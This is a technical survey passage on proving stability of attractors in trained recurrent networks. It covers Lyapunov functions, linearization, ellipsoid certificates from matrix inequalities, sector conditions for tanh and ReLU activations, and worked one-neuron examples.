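# Certified regions of attraction for trained recurrent networks

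## Attractors, basins and what a Lyapunov function proves

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step it computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the current input. Engineers fit these networks to time series, and neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks to model brain circuits.

A trained recurrent network is a dynamical system because it applies the same rule at every step. Its hidden state often settles toward a particular value or a repeating loop of values, called an attractor. Many networks hold a memory or a decision in an attractor, so it matters what happens when noise or an odd input pushes the hidden state away. Standard analysis shows whether the state returns after a tiny push. For larger pushes, the main tool is a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that falls at every step. It can sometimes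 be used to prove that a whole region of states returns to the attractor.

### The network as a map

A recurrent network updates its hidden state by $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, u_t)$, where $h_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$ and $u_t$ is the input. When the input is constant, the update becomes a map $x^+ = f(x)$ from the present hidden state $x$ to the next one, $x^+$. Applying $f$ repeatedly produces a trajectory.

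A fixed point is a state $x^*$ with $f(x^*) = x^*$. A cycle of length $p$ is a loop of $p$ states that the trajectory visits in turn. Each state on the loop is a fixed point of the map that applies $f$ $p$ times, so results about fixed points carry over to cycles. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues, 2021) defines the basin of a fixed point as the set of all starting states from which the trajectory converges to that point with the input held constant. A network with several attractors is multistable.

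Fixing the input is a real restriction because a different input gives a different map, with different basins. Consider a single neuron $x^+ = \tanh(wx + v)$, with feedback weight $w$ and input $v$. For $w$ above 1, according to *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024), this map has one, two or three fixed points depending on $v$. With $w = 2$, it has three when $|v|$ is below about 0.533 and one when $|v|$ is above that value.

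Setting $w = 2$ and $v = 0$ gives the smallest example worth keeping:

$$x^+ = \tanh(2x).$$

The map has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.9575. Its slope at 0 is 2, so small deviations from 0 roughly double at each step and that fixed point is unstable. At ±0.9575 the slope is about 0.166, so a small deviation shrinks to roughly a sixth of its size at each step.

The basin of the positive fixed point is every $x$ above 0. Because $\tanh(2x)$ increases with $x$, any state between 0 and 0.9575 moves to a higher state that is still below 0.9575. The trajectory therefore converges, and its limit must be 0.9575, the only fixed point above 0. By the same argument, trajectories that start above 0.9575 descend to it. By symmetry, negative states converge to −0.9575, and the state 0 stays at 0. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) shows more generally that,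 without input, any feedback weight above 1 produces an unstable middle point, and the two sides of that point are the two basins. If the weight is −2 instead, the two outer fixed points become a single cycle that alternates between 0.9575 and −0.9575. Few networks have basins that can be found exactly, so the half-line $x > 0$ is a good test case for any method that claims to certify a region.

### What linearization shows, and where it stops

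In many dimensions the slope becomes the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of first derivatives of $f$ at the fixed point. Close to $x^*$ the map is nearly linear, so $f(x) - x^* \approx J(x - x^*)$. If every eigenvalue of $J$ has absolute value below 1, $J$ is Schur stable and its powers shrink to zero. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, prove that the fixed point then attracts every state sufficiently near it. If any eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, the fixed point is unstable. A saddle has some eigenvalues with absolute value below 1 and others above 1, so it attracts along some directions and repels along others.

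Researchers mostly find the fixed points of a trained network with the method from Sussillo and Barak's *Opening the Black Box* (2012). They minimize a measure of speed, starting from many states sampled during the network's normal operation, and classify each fixed point by the eigenvalues of its Jacobian. For a discrete map, the measure is $q(x) = \tfrac12\|f(x) - x\|^2$, the form used in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), which is zero exactly at fixed points. Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a 1000-neuron network trained to store three bits. From 600 starting states they found 26 distinct fixed points: eight attractors (one for each possible memory), sixteen saddles with one unstable direction, and two points with four unstable directions. The saddles lie between memories, and the trajectory passes close to one of them when an input pulse is just too weak to flip a bit. *High-rank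 connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) still uses the method, starting from 1000 sampled states.

All of this holds only sufficiently near the fixed point, and the Jacobian does not determine how near that is. For example, the map $x^+ = 0.5x + kx^3$ with $k > 0$ has slope 0.5 at 0 for every $k$, but the basin of 0 extends only to $\sqrt{0.5/k}$ on either side. The basin is the interval from −1 to 1 when $k = 0.5$, and from −0.01 to 0.01 when $k = 5000$.

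Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, that a linear approximation around a fixed point cannot describe the border between two basins, because it holds only in a domain too small to contain a second fixed point. They also object that analysts choose by judgment how slow a state must be to count as a "slow point". In a 100-neuron network trained to make a two-way decision, they found that an unstable fixed point separated the basins of the two choices, much as in the one-neuron example. That point moved as the sensory input changed.

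There is a second trap. Schur stability does not mean that the distance to the fixed point shrinks at every step. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, studied the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier whose recurrent core has 4096 neurons. With memory and attended features frozen, Hannagan located 3055 fixed points across images and time steps. The largest absolute eigenvalue had a median of 0.15 and never exceeded 0.95. But the largest singular value, the most that the Jacobian can stretch any vector in one step, had a median of 3.2 and reached 74. A small two-by-two matrix shows how both can be true:

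$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 3 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues of $J$ are 0.1, yet $J$ maps the vector $(0, 1)$ to $(3, 0.1)$, which is three times as long. Later steps shrink it to $(0.6, 0.01)$ and then $(0.09, 0.001)$. Plain distance from the fixed point is therefore the wrong measure of progress for such a network. A Lyapunov function replaces it with a measure that decreases at every step until the state reaches the fixed point.

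### The Lyapunov theorem

Let $f$ be continuous with a fixed point $x^*$. Let $B$ be a closed, bounded set with $x^*$ in its interior, for instance a box, and let $V$ be a continuous function on the whole state space. Suppose that

1. $V(x^*) = 0$, and $V(x) > 0$ for every other $x$ in $B$;
2. $V(f(x)) < V(x)$ for every $x$ in $B$ other than $x^*$.

Choose a level $c > 0$, let $S$ be the set of states in $B$ with $V(x) \le c$, and suppose also that

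3. $f(x)$ lies in $B$ for every $x$ in $S$.

Then no trajectory that starts in $S$ ever leaves it, and every such trajectory converges to $x^*$.

**Proof.** For any $x_0$ in $S$, condition 3 gives $f(x_0) \in B$ and condition 2 gives $V(f(x_0)) \le V(x_0) \le c$, so $f(x_0)$ is also in $S$. By induction, the entire trajectory stays in $S$. That is, $S$ is forward-invariant.

The values $V(x_t)$ never increase along the trajectory and are never negative, so they converge to a limit $\ell \ge 0$. Suppose $\ell$ were positive. The states in $S$ with $V(x) \ge \ell$ form a closed, bounded set that excludes $x^*$. On that set the drop $V(x) - V(f(x))$ is continuous and positive, so it has a smallest value $\gamma > 0$. The trajectory stays in the set, so $V$ falls by at least $\gamma$ at every step. After more than $c/\gamma$ steps $V$ would be negative, which is impossible, so $\ell = 0$.

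Last, pass from $V$ back to the state. Pick any small distance $\varepsilon$. Over the states in $S$ that lie at least $\varepsilon$ from $x^*$, $V$ has a smallest value $m > 0$. Once $V(x_t)$ drops below $m$, the trajectory is within $\varepsilon$ of $x^*$, and it remains there because $V$ never rises again. That is convergence. It is also stability, since a trajectory that starts close enough to $x^*$ has $V$ below $m$ from the outset. ∎

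The proof requires only inequalities about a single application of $f$, without solving for a trajectory, so the method suits neural networks, whose long-run behavior nobody can write down. Finding $V$ is the hard part. The simplest candidates are quadratic functions, and Bof and colleagues use one built from the Jacobian to prove their local result.

### Why decrease on a box is not enough

Conditions 1 and 2 can hold on a box that does not lie in the basin, because a trajectory can leave the box and reach states where $V$ does not decrease. In the one-neuron example, let $V$ be the squared distance to 0.9575. From the state −2 the next state is about −0.999, so the distance falls from 2.96 to 1.96 in one step, but the trajectory ends at −0.9575.

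A two-dimensional map shows that a trajectory can diverge even if it starts in a box where $V$ decreases at every state except the origin. Let each step rotate the state by 45 degrees and multiply its length by $0.95 + \max(0, m - 1)$, where $m$ is the larger of the two coordinates in absolute value. Inside the box $[-1,1]^2$ the factor is exactly 0.95, so $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ decreases everywhere except at the origin. From the corner $(1, 1)$, the first step lowers $V$ from 2 to 1.805 but lands on $(0, 1.34)$, outside the box, where the factor exceeds 1. The length then grows to 1.74, 2.05 and 4.09 over the next three steps, and the trajectory diverges.

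The usual fix is to choose $c$ so that the whole sublevel set, meaning every state anywhere with $V(x) \le c$, lies inside $B$. Condition 3 then holds automatically, because $V(f(x)) \le c$ places the next state in the sublevel set, and so in $B$. The certified region for a given $V$ is the largest sublevel set that fits inside the region where decrease holds. For the rotating map, this is the disc of radius 1, which excludes the corners of the box.

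In discrete time, a trajectory can leave the box without touching its boundary. For continuous-time systems, *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024) adds to the decrease condition a check that the function exceeds $c$ everywhere on the boundary of the box. That is enough because a continuous trajectory has to cross the boundary of the sublevel set before it can get out, as *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) argues. But a recurrent network moves in jumps, so if $V$ is also below $c$ somewhere outside the box, one step can land there. Bof and colleagues overlook this in their proof of the theorem, where they infer that the trajectory stays in a ball simply because $V$ does not rise. Their conclusion of local stability still holds, since for small enough $c$ the continuity of $f$ keeps the next state in the ball. A claim about a region of stated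 size would be harder to repair.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) imposes condition 3 directly, which also gives a larger certified region. It illustrates this with a map that multiplies a two-dimensional state by 0.9. The largest disc inside the box $[-1,1]^2$ has area 3.14, but the map keeps every state in the box inside it, so the certified region is the whole box, with area 4. The gain is smaller for the rotating map, where the admissible level rises from 1 to about 1.108. In both cases, containment must be checked separately from decrease, as in the verification procedure of *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026).

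### Three claims of different strength

People who call an attractor "stable" may mean any of three things. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) distinguishes them and gives each its own kind of certificate. The weakest claim is that the fixed point is locally stable, so that trajectories starting in some region around it converge to it, though the region's size and shape are unknown. A stronger claim is that all trajectories starting in a specified set converge to the fixed point. The strongest is that these trajectories also avoid a specified set of forbidden states on the way.

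The one-neuron network shows how the three claims differ. The slope of 0.166 at 0.9575 establishes local stability there, and the monotonicity argument shows that every state between 0.1 and 2 converges. If the band from 0.5 to 0.6 is forbidden, a trajectory from 0.1 avoids it, passing through 0.197 and 0.375 to 0.636. A trajectory from 0.15 goes to 0.291 and then to 0.525, which is inside the band. Both starting states are in the basin, but only 0.1 satisfies the third claim.

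Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, make the third claim precise for maps of this kind. They define the safe domain of attraction as the set of states whose trajectories converge and never leave an allowed set, and prove that it is forward-invariant and open. Because it is open, every safe state has some margin around it. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, extend the definition to attracting sets larger than a point and require convergence under every disturbance from a known bounded set.

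If a certified region is forward-invariant, part of the third claim follows without further proof, because trajectories that start in the region avoid everything outside it. *LyZNet* (2024), a software tool for learning and checking Lyapunov functions, relies on this fact for its link to safety. The fact doesn't help with the forbidden band above, which lies inside the interval that converges. All three claims concern the map $f$ and don't establish that a physical system behaves like $f$.

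Papers in this literature define "region of attraction" differently. *LyZNet* uses it for any forward-invariant subset of the basin, while *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the whole basin. It is safer to call the whole set the basin, whether or not anyone can compute it, and to call any subset proven to lie inside it a certified region.

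### Where should the proof come from?

Researchers disagree about how to find a Lyapunov function $V$. One approach leaves the trained network unchanged and uses convex optimization to search for $V$ within a family chosen in advance, such as quadratic functions or polynomials. If the search succeeds, the proof applies to the network people want to use. Harting and colleagues object that the optimization becomes computationally demanding and numerically fragile when the network has many neurons, and that the certified regions tend to be small. Serry and colleagues attribute the small regions to the fixed family of functions.

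A more recent approach trains a second neural network to serve as $V$, which allows $V$ to take more general shapes. But training enforces decrease only at finitely many states, so a separate program has to check the rest. According to Harting and colleagues, this check ends up certifying a smaller sublevel set than the one learned. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. They argue that older checkers scale badly because they make poor use of graphics processors, and that methods which compute guaranteed bounds over many small boxes in parallel scale much better.

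Other researchers propose building stability into the network before training, so that no later check is necessary. This can be a serious limitation, because a network with one globally attracting state forgets its past under constant input. Lambrechts and colleagues found that networks learned tasks requiring long memory only once their number of stable states grew. Harting and colleagues accept this limitation of global convergence and propose an architecture whose single certified attractor has a bounded basin.

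The last approach maps basins by simulation, without a proof. Hannagan restarted the frozen 4096-neuron core 3456 times, from random states and from the states of other images, and every run reached the same fixed point. This is good evidence that no second large basin exists, but with fewer than one start per dimension, the runs could have missed a narrow basin.

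## Ellipsoids certified from the linearization and from matrix inequalities

The oldest way to find a Lyapunov function starts from the Jacobian from the fixed-point analysis. It gives a quadratic function whose sublevel sets are ellipsoids, so checking whether a state lies in the certified region takes one matrix multiplication. The main difficulty is finding an ellipsoid large enough to be useful.

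### A quadratic function from the Jacobian

Let $z = x - x^*$ be the deviation from the fixed point and let $A$ be the Jacobian there. Choose a symmetric positive definite matrix $Q$, for instance the identity, and solve

$$A^\top P A - P = -Q$$

for $P$. This discrete Lyapunov equation is a set of linear equations in the entries of $P$. If $A$ is Schur stable, the only solution is the convergent sum

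$$P = Q + A^\top Q A + (A^\top)^2 Q A^2 + \dots$$

With $Q = I$, the function $V(z) = z^\top P z$ adds up the squared distances from the fixed point along the whole linearized trajectory that starts at $z$. Each step removes the first term of that sum, so $V$ falls even when the distance itself grows. Take the two-by-two Jacobian from before, with both eigenvalues 0.1 and an off-diagonal entry of 3. The equation gives

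$$P \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.31 \\ 0.31 & 10.38 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Over the first two steps from $(0,1)$, the distance from the fixed point rises from 1 to 3 and then falls to 0.6, while $V$ falls from 10.38 to 9.38 and then to 0.37.

### Bounding what the linearization omits

The network itself follows $z^+ = Az + h(z)$, where $h$ collects everything the linearization leaves out. Substituting this into $V$ gives

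$$V(z^+) - V(z) = -z^\top Q z + 2 z^\top A^\top P\, h(z) + h(z)^\top P\, h(z).$$

If the network is twice differentiable, $h(z)$ shrinks like $\|z\|^2$ near the fixed point. The first term then outweighs the other two close to that point, and a bound on $h$ gives a radius within which this holds.

Serry and Liu (2024), in *Underapproximating Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, turn this into an explicit level. They choose a box around the fixed point with half-widths $R_i$. Interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed ranges for formulas, then bounds the second derivatives over the box and supplies constants $\eta_i$ with $|h_i(z)| \le \tfrac12 \eta_i \|z\|^2$. The change in $V$ is at most $\|z\|^2$ times

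$$-\lambda_{\min}(Q) + \beta\sqrt{V} + \alpha V,$$

$$\beta = \big\||P^{1/2}|\,\eta\big\|\,\big\|P^{1/2}AP^{-1/2}\big\|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|P\|\,\|\eta\|^2}{4\lambda_{\min}(P)}.$$

Here $|P^{1/2}|$ is the matrix of absolute values. The expression is a quadratic in $\sqrt V$, and it stays negative for $V < c_1$, where

$$\sqrt{c_1} = \frac{-\beta + \sqrt{\beta^2 + 4\alpha\lambda_{\min}(Q)}}{2\alpha}.$$

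The ellipsoid $V \le c$ must also fit inside the box, which requires $c \le c_2 = \min_i R_i^2/(P^{-1})_{ii}$. Any level $c$ below both bounds gives a certified region, and a trajectory that starts in this region cannot jump out of it because the whole sublevel set lies in the box. Both bounds are positive, so every fixed point of a smooth network with a Schur-stable Jacobian has a certified region. The factor $\alpha$ contains the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $P$, which is about 10 in the two-by-two example. Networks whose Jacobians stretch some directions strongly therefore tend to have small certified regions.

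The neuron $x^+ = \tanh(2x)$ shows how much the bound gives away. At the fixed point 0.9575 the slope is 0.166. The second derivative of $\tanh(2x)$ never exceeds 3.08 in absolute value, so $|h(z)| \le 1.54 z^2$ and

$$|z^+| \le (0.166 + 1.54|z|)\,|z|.$$

The right side is smaller than $|z|$ when $|z| < 0.834/1.54 \approx 0.54$. This certifies the states from about 0.42 to 1.50, and the general formula gives the same radius. But $V = z^2$ decreases whenever $0 < |z| < 0.9575$, which covers every state between 0 and 1.915 except the fixed point. The basin is even larger and contains every positive state.

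The bound gives a radius of 0.54 instead of 0.9575 because it assumes that the curvature is at its worst everywhere and always pushes the state away from the fixed point. Bounding the curvature only over the region in question raises the radius only to 0.56. A quadratic sublevel set cannot include the states above 1.915 because it is symmetric about the fixed point and the unstable point at 0 limits it on one side.

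### Enlarging the first ellipsoid

Serry and colleagues measured the first of these losses in 2025. They computed $c_1$ from the remainder bound, then used a verification program to find the largest level up to which the same quadratic function decreases. The program requires a drop of at least a fixed size, which is impossible at the fixed point because the drop there is zero. It therefore checks only the shell between the two levels, and the linearization covers the region inside $c_1$.

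| System in Serry and colleagues | State dimension | Level from the remainder bound | Level after verification | Growth in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 1.78 | 11.14 | 2.5 times |
| Two-machine power system | 2 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 2.0 times |
| Two-generator power system | 4 | 1.34 | 140.6 | 10.2 times |

In the four-dimensional system, the ellipsoid's volume grows by a factor of about 11,000. In the first two systems, the region also has to avoid obstacles, which may have limited its growth. None of the three systems is a recurrent network, but the remainder bound does not use the form of $f$, so it would be just as loose for one. In 2026 Serry and colleagues extended the construction to systems with disturbances, where one matrix $P$ has to work for a whole set of linearizations.

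Serry and Liu enlarge the region without a new Lyapunov function. If every trajectory starting in a set converges, so does every trajectory that enters the set one step later. The states that $f$ maps into a certified region therefore form another certified region, at least as large, and the construction can be repeated. They prove that the union of all these regions is the entire basin, restricted to the states the user allows. For the neuron, one step back from the interval between 0.42 and 1.50 gives every state above 0.22, because $\tanh$ never exceeds 1. Ten steps back give every state above 0.0004.

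To test whether a state belongs to the $k$-th set, one runs the network for $k$ steps and checks whether the resulting state is in the ellipsoid. Apart from rounding error, a simulation that ends inside a certified ellipsoid therefore proves convergence from its starting state. With such an ellipsoid around the fixed point of the 4096-neuron core, each of Hannagan's 3456 restarts that entered it would have proved convergence from that start. Serry and Liu went 80 steps back for the two-machine system and tested three states. Two belonged to the set, while the third did not and its trajectory left the allowed region before converging. The method is limited to testing one state at a time. Showing that a whole set of states lies in the $k$-th set requires reasoning about $k$ stacked copies of the network.

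### Sector conditions and the S-procedure

The remainder bound treats the nonlinearity as an unknown curve. In a recurrent network it is a known function, such as $\tanh$, applied separately to each neuron. La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, use this knowledge. They study networks of the form

$$x^+ = A_\circ x + B_\sigma\,\sigma(Cx),$$

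where each component of $\sigma$ is increasing, has slope at most 1 and slope exactly 1 at zero, and stays between −1 and 1. Let $q(y) = y - \sigma(y)$ be the amount by which the activation falls short of a straight line. The network becomes

$$x^+ = Ax + B\,q(Cx), \qquad A = A_\circ + B_\sigma C, \quad B = -B_\sigma.$$

Since $q$ has slope zero at the origin, $A$ is the Jacobian there. For the plain network $x^+ = \tanh(Wx)$, both $A$ and $C$ equal $W$, and $B = -I$.

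For positive $y$, the value $\sigma(y)$ lies between 0 and $y$, so $q(y)$ does too. For negative $y$ the order reverses. Either way,

$$q(y)\,\big(y - q(y)\big) \ge 0.$$

This inequality is a sector condition, which confines the graph of $q$ between the lines of slope 0 and slope 1. There is one such inequality per neuron. Multiplying each by a positive weight and adding them gives $2q^\top \Lambda (Cx - q) \ge 0$ for any diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with positive diagonal entries.

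The aim is to show that $V(x) = x^\top P x$ decreases for every pair $(x, q)$ that the network can produce. Suppose that

$$V(Ax + Bq) - V(x) + 2q^\top \Lambda(Cx - q) < 0$$

for every nonzero pair $(x,q)$, including pairs the network cannot produce. For the pairs it can produce, the last term is zero or positive, so the change in $V$ must be negative. Control theorists call this exchange of a side condition for a weighted extra term the S-procedure. What remains is a quadratic form in the stacked vector $(x, q)$, and it is negative exactly when its matrix is negative definite:

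$$\begin{pmatrix} A^\top P A - P & A^\top P B + C^\top \Lambda \\ B^\top P A + \Lambda C & B^\top P B - 2\Lambda \end{pmatrix} \prec 0.$$

The condition is linear in the unknowns $P$ and $\Lambda$, so it is a linear matrix inequality, and a convex solver either finds a solution or reports that none exists. Solvers work in floating point, so a careful user checks the returned matrices separately.

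### Why the global condition often fails

If this inequality has a solution, every trajectory converges to the origin, so it has no solution for a network with a second attractor. La Bella and colleagues show that it also has no solution in many other cases, because a solution requires $A$ and $A_\circ$ to be Schur stable with the same quadratic Lyapunov function. The sector condition allows both $q = 0$, which reduces the network to $x^+ = Ax$, and $q = Cx$, which reduces it to $x^+ = A_\circ x$. A solution must prove convergence for both linear maps. In the second map the activations contribute nothing, so the linear part must be stable on its own. A controller with an integrator, which keeps a running total of the error, violates this requirement because it gives $A_\circ$ an eigenvalue of 1.

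A single neuron illustrates this:

$$x^+ = 1.2x - 0.7\tanh(x).$$

The map's slope at 0 is 0.5, so the origin attracts nearby states. For large $|x|$ the linear term dominates the bounded $\tanh$ term, and the state grows. The map is increasing and has two more fixed points at about ±3.49, so the basin of the origin is the interval between them. Here $A = 0.5$ but $A_\circ = 1.2$, and the global inequality has no solution.

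### Narrowing the sector

The remedy is a weaker certificate that describes the activation only over a limited range. For small $y$, $\tanh(y)$ is close to $y$, so $q(y)$ is much smaller than $y$. For any $h > 0$ there is a range $|y| \le \bar y(h)$ on which $q(y)$ lies between 0 and $y/(1+h)$. A larger $h$ gives a narrower sector and a shorter range. For $\tanh$, $\bar y$ is about 2.98 at $h = 0.5$, 1.92 at $h = 1$ and 1.29 at $h = 2$.

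La Bella and colleagues allow each neuron its own $h_i$ and collect them in a diagonal matrix $H$. The inequality keeps its form, except that the lower-right block becomes $B^\top P B - 2\Lambda(I + H)$, which makes it easier to satisfy. A second requirement keeps the ellipsoid $x^\top P x \le 1$ inside the range where the narrower sector holds:

$$C_i P^{-1} C_i^\top \le \bar y_i(h_i)^2 \quad \text{for every neuron } i,$$

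where $C_i$ is the $i$-th row of $C$. When both hold, the ellipsoid is forward-invariant and lies in the basin.

For the neuron above, the matrix inequality has a solution exactly when $h > 0.4$, and $\bar y(0.4)$ is 3.49. The certified interval can therefore come arbitrarily close to the full basin. The remainder bound for the same neuron certifies a radius of at most 1.86.

The paper's most useful result is the lemma that the sector-narrowing condition has a solution if and only if $A$ is Schur stable. La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024) give a short proof in the preprint of the same title.

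1. The upper-left block, $A^\top P A - P$, must be negative definite, which is possible only if $A$ is Schur stable.
2. Conversely, if $A$ is Schur stable, choose $P$ so that this block is negative definite, choose any $\Lambda$, and make $H$ large. The lower-right block then becomes so negative that the whole matrix is negative definite.
3. The ellipsoid may still stick out of the range that goes with this large $H$. Multiplying $P$ and $\Lambda$ by the same large number leaves the matrix inequality true and shrinks the ellipsoid until it fits.

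So whenever the linearization shows that the origin is stable, convex optimization can find a certified region of attraction. The shrinking factor in the third step can be as large as needed, so the lemma doesn't guarantee a region of any particular size. We have to solve the inequality for each network to find out whether its region is large enough to be useful.

The certificate's proof uses only the sector inequalities, so the certificate holds for every activation function that satisfies them. For example, a hardware approximation of $\tanh$ that stays in the sector has the same certified region. La Bella and colleagues checked the scalar inequalities for several values of $h$ in Coq, a program that verifies formal proofs.

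### The auxiliary-function condition

La Bella and colleagues offer a second regional condition, which borrows from older work on actuators that saturate abruptly. Let $\mathrm{sat}(y)$ clip $y$ to the interval from −1 to 1, and let $\mathrm{dz}(y) = y - \mathrm{sat}(y)$ be the part it cuts off. For any row vector $G_i$,

$$\mathrm{dz}(y)\,\big(\mathrm{sat}(y) + G_i x\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } |G_i x| \le 1.$$

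If $y$ is inside the clipping range, the first factor is zero. If it is outside, $\mathrm{sat}(y)$ is ±1, and adding a number no larger than 1 in absolute value cannot reverse its sign. The solver can choose $G$, which determines the shape of the region where the inequality holds.

This inequality is false for $\tanh$, which is not linear even near zero. The paper introduces an auxiliary function $\psi(y) = \mathrm{sat}(y) - \tanh(y)$ and shows that it lies between 0 and $0.2384\,y$, where 0.2384 is $1 - \tanh(1)$. The S-procedure then takes two weighted terms, one for the clipping and one for $\psi$. This gives a larger matrix inequality that needs only one solve, because $G$ enters linearly after a change of variables.

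The guarantee is weaker here because Schur stability of $A$ ensures a solution only if the constant bounding $\psi$ is small enough, and for $\tanh$ that constant is fixed. The neuron $x^+ = 1.6x - 0.7\tanh(x)$ has slope 0.9 at the origin, so it is locally stable. But the auxiliary-function condition has no solution for it, because the allowance for $\psi$ alone raises the effective slope to $0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2384 \approx 1.07$. Sector narrowing certifies nearly all of the neuron's basin, which extends to ±0.72.

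### Making the ellipsoid as large as possible

Both conditions become linear in $S = P^{-1}$ after a change of variables, and the certified set is $x^\top S^{-1} x \le 1$. Maximizing $\log\det S$ gives the ellipsoid of greatest volume, while maximizing the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ gives the one that contains the largest ball. Both problems are convex. The second is better for determining how far the state can be pushed in any direction and still return to the attractor.

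Sector narrowing needs an outer loop because $H$ multiplies another unknown. La Bella and colleagues first find the smallest uniform $h$ for which the inequality has a solution. They then raise $h$ in small steps, solve a convex problem at each, and keep the largest ellipsoid. Small values of $h$ leave the widest range for the ellipsoid but barely satisfy the matrix inequality, so the best value can lie somewhat above the minimum. The published program for the smallest $h$ has a sign error. It minimizes $-\gamma_u$, which has no lower bound, but the algorithm needs to minimize $\gamma_u$.

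### The pH-neutralization test

La Bella and colleagues tried both conditions on a simulated chemical process in which a flow of alkaline solution controls the pH of a mixture. They generated 30,000 samples, one every 25 seconds, and fitted an echo state network, a recurrent network with a simplified training procedure. With three hidden states, the network reached a fit of 73% on validation data. They then designed a feedback controller with an integrator, requiring a certified ellipsoid for each candidate. As the theory predicts, the global condition had no solution.

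Both regional conditions produced working controllers for the three-state network, but controllers that suppressed disturbances more strongly had smaller certified ellipsoids. At comparable performance, the auxiliary-function condition gave the larger ellipsoid. However, the design method based on it ran into numerical problems with more than three states. The sector-narrowing method found a solution at every size tested, up to 50 states. The paper lists the sizes as "{3, 50}", which may mean a range or only those two values.

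The evidence on scaling is therefore thin, though it favors the method with the stronger lemma. The auxiliary-function condition gave larger regions on this one benchmark, but it does not do so in general. For the neuron $x^+ = 1.2x - 0.7\tanh(x)$, it cannot certify anything beyond a radius of about 1.91, while sector narrowing approaches 3.49. Neither ellipsoid was compared with the true basin, so the test does not show how much of the basin the certificates missed.

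### Fixed points away from the origin

So far the fixed point has been at the origin, where every neuron sits in the middle of its activation curve. An attractor that stores a memory usually holds some neurons near saturation. For a network $x^+ = A_\circ x + B_\sigma\sigma(Cx + b)$ with bias $b$, let $z = x - x^*$ and let $v^* = Cx^* + b$ be the inputs to the neurons at the fixed point. Subtracting the fixed-point equation gives

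$$z^+ = A_\circ z + B_\sigma\big[\sigma(v^* + Cz) - \sigma(v^*)\big].$$

The bracket acts as a new activation function that passes through zero. This activation violates the assumptions above because its slope at zero is $\sigma'(v^*)$ instead of 1. A constant input only moves $v^*$, but a changing input requires more terms in the inequality.

*Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues, 2025) handles the shift with a sector condition on differences. If two points lie within $\bar v(h)$ of zero, the change in $q$ between them is at most $1/h$ times the change in the neuron's input. For $\tanh$, $\bar v(h) = \operatorname{artanh}(1/\sqrt h)$. If the fixed point is at $v_i^*$, the region can extend only $\bar v_i(h_i) - |v_i^*|$ from it in the input of neuron $i$. As before, raising $h$ makes the inequality easier to solve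 and the region smaller.

This works for a controller that holds a system near a moderate operating point, but it fails for a stored memory. For $\tanh(2x)$ at 0.9575, the neuron's input is 1.915. The condition on differences still allows $q$ to stay constant, as it would if the neuron had slope 1. The deviation would then double at each step, so no quadratic function can decrease.

A sector centered on the fixed point certifies a larger region. It bounds the slope of the line from the fixed point on the activation curve to any other point on the curve. For $\tanh$ with the fixed point at input 1.915, this slope is between 0 and 0.5 for every positive input and equals 0.5 at input zero. With feedback weight 2, the next deviation is therefore smaller than the present one at every state between 0 and 1.915. This certifies the full radius of 0.9575, compared with 0.54 from the remainder bound.

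The same idea extends the lemma to any fixed point of a smooth network. Let

$$r_i(y) = \sigma'(v_i^*)\,y - \big[\sigma(v_i^* + y) - \sigma(v_i^*)\big]$$

be the shortfall from the tangent at the fixed point. The network becomes $z^+ = Az - B_\sigma r(Cz)$, where $A$ is now the Jacobian at $x^*$. On a short enough range $|r_i(y)|$ is at most a small multiple of $|y|$, and the multiple goes to zero with the range. The resulting matrix inequality has a solution once the ranges are small enough, provided $A$ is Schur stable. Scaling $P$ up then fits the ellipsoid inside those ranges. So every attracting fixed point that passes the eigenvalue test, saturated or not, has a certified ellipsoid within reach of convex optimization.

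### Tighter constraints for ReLU networks

A network with ReLU activations, $\phi(v) = \max(v, 0)$, is piecewise linear. If no neuron's input is exactly zero at the fixed point, the network is exactly linear around it and the remainder $h$ vanishes until some neuron switches on or off. Suppose neuron $i$ keeps its state as long as $g_i^\top z \le b_i$. The largest ellipsoid that avoids every switch has level

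$$c = \min_i \frac{b_i^2}{g_i^\top P^{-1} g_i},$$

and any level below it gives a certified region. Going further means describing what happens after a switch.

ReLU has slope between 0 and 1, so the general sector conditions apply, but they ignore most of its known properties. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) starts from three exact properties: $\phi(v) \ge 0$, $\phi(v) \ge v$, and $\phi(v)(v - \phi(v)) = 0$. Because the last is an equality, its weight in the S-procedure may have either sign. The first two mean that $\phi(v)$ and $\phi(v) - v$ are nonnegative, so the product of any two such quantities, even from different neurons, is also nonnegative. These products give the solver constraints that link different neurons, which single-neuron sector conditions cannot provide.

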